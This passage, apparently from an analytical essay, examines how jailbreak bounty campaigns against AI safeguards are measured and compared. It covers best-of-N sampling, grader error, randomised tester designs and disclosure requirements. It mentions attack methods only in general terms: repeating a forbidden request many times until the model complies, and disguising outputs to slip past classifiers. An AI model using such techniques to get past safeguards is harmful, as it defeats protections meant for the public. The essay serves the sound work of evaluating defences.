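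Their example of an incoherent comparison comes from medicine. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that does not show the new drug is better. The two figures measure survival over different periods, so adding more patients would not make them comparable.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a well-known jailbreaking paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. For each forbidden request, its own method generated 392 answers under various settings and selected the most promising for judgement, while the rival method generated only one. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer each time, someone who asks 392 times has a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 undisguised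 requests up to 50 times each, with settings that made the answers vary widely, an older model with openly available weights complied at least once with 83 per cent of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another group's study had scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different grader.

Comparisons between bounty campaigns can mislead when one campaign lets testers make more attempts than another. Using a rate per query avoids the most basic error, because the extra attempts are counted in the denominator. However, Anthropic's estimate is still the number of high-risk attacks per query by a particular group of testers under particular terms. Once the terms changed, the campaigns measured different quantities, and more precise estimates would not have made them comparable.

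Measurement validity depends largely on the grader. If a fraction *α* of attacks truly succeed, the measured rate will be

*α* × (share of real successes the grader passes) + (1 − *α*) × (share of failures it wrongly passes)

A grader can be equally accurate on two systems but pass different shares of real successes and of failures on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader correctly judges 80 per cent of the answers from each, yet the measured success rates are 60 and 46 per cent. This happens if, for instance, the grader passes 90 per cent of real successes and 30 per cent of failures on one system, but 76 and 16 per cent on the other.

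Changing the grader can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one jailbreak whose success rate, as scored by a simple rule, was 24 per cent against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

Anthropic's newer classifiers could change the grader's errors even if the grader stays the same. If the exchange classifier forces testers to disguise their answers more heavily, the grader may fail to recognise some that a determined attacker could decode, and the system will look stronger than it is. Testers who have studied old rubrics may produce more answers that satisfy the grader without being useful, which makes the system look weaker than it is.

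Even a grader with constant error rates distorts the comparison as genuine attacks become rarer. Suppose it passes 90 per cent of genuine attacks and 5 per cent of worthless ones, and each campaign receives 40 worthless reports. If testers submit ten genuine attacks against the old system and five against the new one, the grader will pass about 11 and 6.5 reports respectively, so a twofold improvement will look like a 1.7-fold one.

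The criticism by Chouldechova and colleagues applies when someone turns the jailbreaks found into a rate and ranks systems by it. They do not object to red-teaming that only looks for weaknesses. A single working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, whatever the campaign's terms, and a developer can fix it without comparing it to anything.

### Designs that would make campaigns comparable

The strongest remedy is to assign testers at random to the old or new system, in the same weeks and on the same terms. Any effect of the reward, the questions or the testers' experience then applies equally to both systems. The developer should also hide which system each person is attacking, as Gray Swan did with its anonymous labels, so that nobody gives up early on the one with the better reputation.

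Assigning testers to systems by coin toss is risky when a few people make most of the finds. If a campaign has five outstanding testers, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that at least four will attack the same system. The developer should instead pair testers with similar past results and send one of each pair to each system. It could also have everyone attack both systems in random order, which removes differences in skill between the two groups altogether, but people will carry ideas from the first system to the second.

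The main drawback is the cost, which could reach $2.45 million for seventy finds at up to $35,000 each. Half the testers would also spend their time on a safeguard that the developer is about to retire. Testers assigned to the stronger system would earn less through no fault of their own, though the developer could offset this with a fixed payment to everyone. A smaller trial that compared how many questions each tester got answered would be much cheaper and nearly as informative.

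If a developer can't randomise the terms, it can rerun the old system on the new ones. If Anthropic had offered the last-generation system again with free access and the revised rewards, it could have seen whether the terms changed the rate. The rerun would also be the positive control that Kaur recommends. Testers who remember the old attacks could resubmit them, so the developer would have to count new techniques separately. The result might still be ambiguous. If the rerun had the same number of queries and produced six finds instead of 13, there would be an 8 per cent chance of a drop at least that large even if the terms had no effect.

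A cheaper option is to compare the systems on the four of Anthropic's eight questions that both campaigns used. Anthropic could count the attacks on each system that got answers to at least three of those four. An attack with an 80 per cent chance of success on each question would do this 82 per cent of the time, slightly more often than it would get answers to more than five of eight. This comparison removes any difference in difficulty between old and new questions, but not the effects of pay and free access, and success on four questions is weak evidence that an attack is general. The comparison would also be less reliable if the rubrics that Anthropic showed testers covered the retained questions as well as the retired ones, because later testers would then have had the marking scheme.

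Regrading old reports fixes even less, but any developer that has kept the original exchanges can do it in a few days. One grader should mark the reports from every campaign against the same rubrics, without knowing which system each answer came from. This corrects for changes in the grader or the threshold, but it cannot recover attacks that testers never submitted. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless they have logged their experiments in great detail. Reanalysing existing logs was not enough for their own case study, so they ran new experiments.

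The weakest remedy, available to every developer, is to publish sensitivity bounds like those above, giving the measured difference and the size of the bias that would cancel it. Bounds don't reduce the uncertainty, but they let readers apply their own judgement. Someone who thinks the new terms could not have halved the number of counted finds can accept that the two-stage system is an improvement, unless the difference is due to chance.

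Standing programmes make comparison even harder. Anthropic's current programme always uses the latest model and classifiers, so the target can change from week to week. That is the right choice for finding weaknesses in the product people are using. But dividing a year's finds by its queries would average results from several systems, and splitting the year by version may leave only one or two finds for each. The programme also uses only biological questions, whereas the four campaigns also covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, so its results cannot simply extend the series.

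### What a report must disclose

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a red-team result. Several are hard to fill in, such as how often the same procedure would break an acceptable system. But developers often leave out even the basic numbers, which are not hard to report. In nine public documents from leading developers, she found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

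Even exact numbers can mislead if they count different things. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports four failures in 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported how many prompts failed rather than how many answers did, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

Feffer and colleagues go further and call results uninterpretable without the instructions that produced them. That is too strong for a working universal jailbreak, but fair for a comparison between campaigns. A developer can meet most of the need without revealing a single question or attack. Anyone who uses one campaign to claim that a safeguard is stronger than another should publish:

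- the dates, the version of the safeguard, the guarded model and the refusal rate, with any changes made during the campaign
- the full payment schedule, including what partial attacks earn, and every difference from the terms of the campaign used for comparison
- how many questions are new, how many reports passed on each question, and whether testers saw any rubrics
- how many testers were active, how many had taken part before, and how many worked for more than 10, 50 and 100 hours
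- total queries and estimated hours for every campaign, with the rule for excluding users and the result under a different rule
- the number of reports at each number of questions answered, how many people they came from, and any jailbreaks that the developer excluded or learned of outside the programme
- the grader's error rates for each system, checked by people who don't know which system produced the answer
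- an interval for the difference between the systems, the smallest difference the campaigns could reliably have detected, and the bias that would erase the one they found
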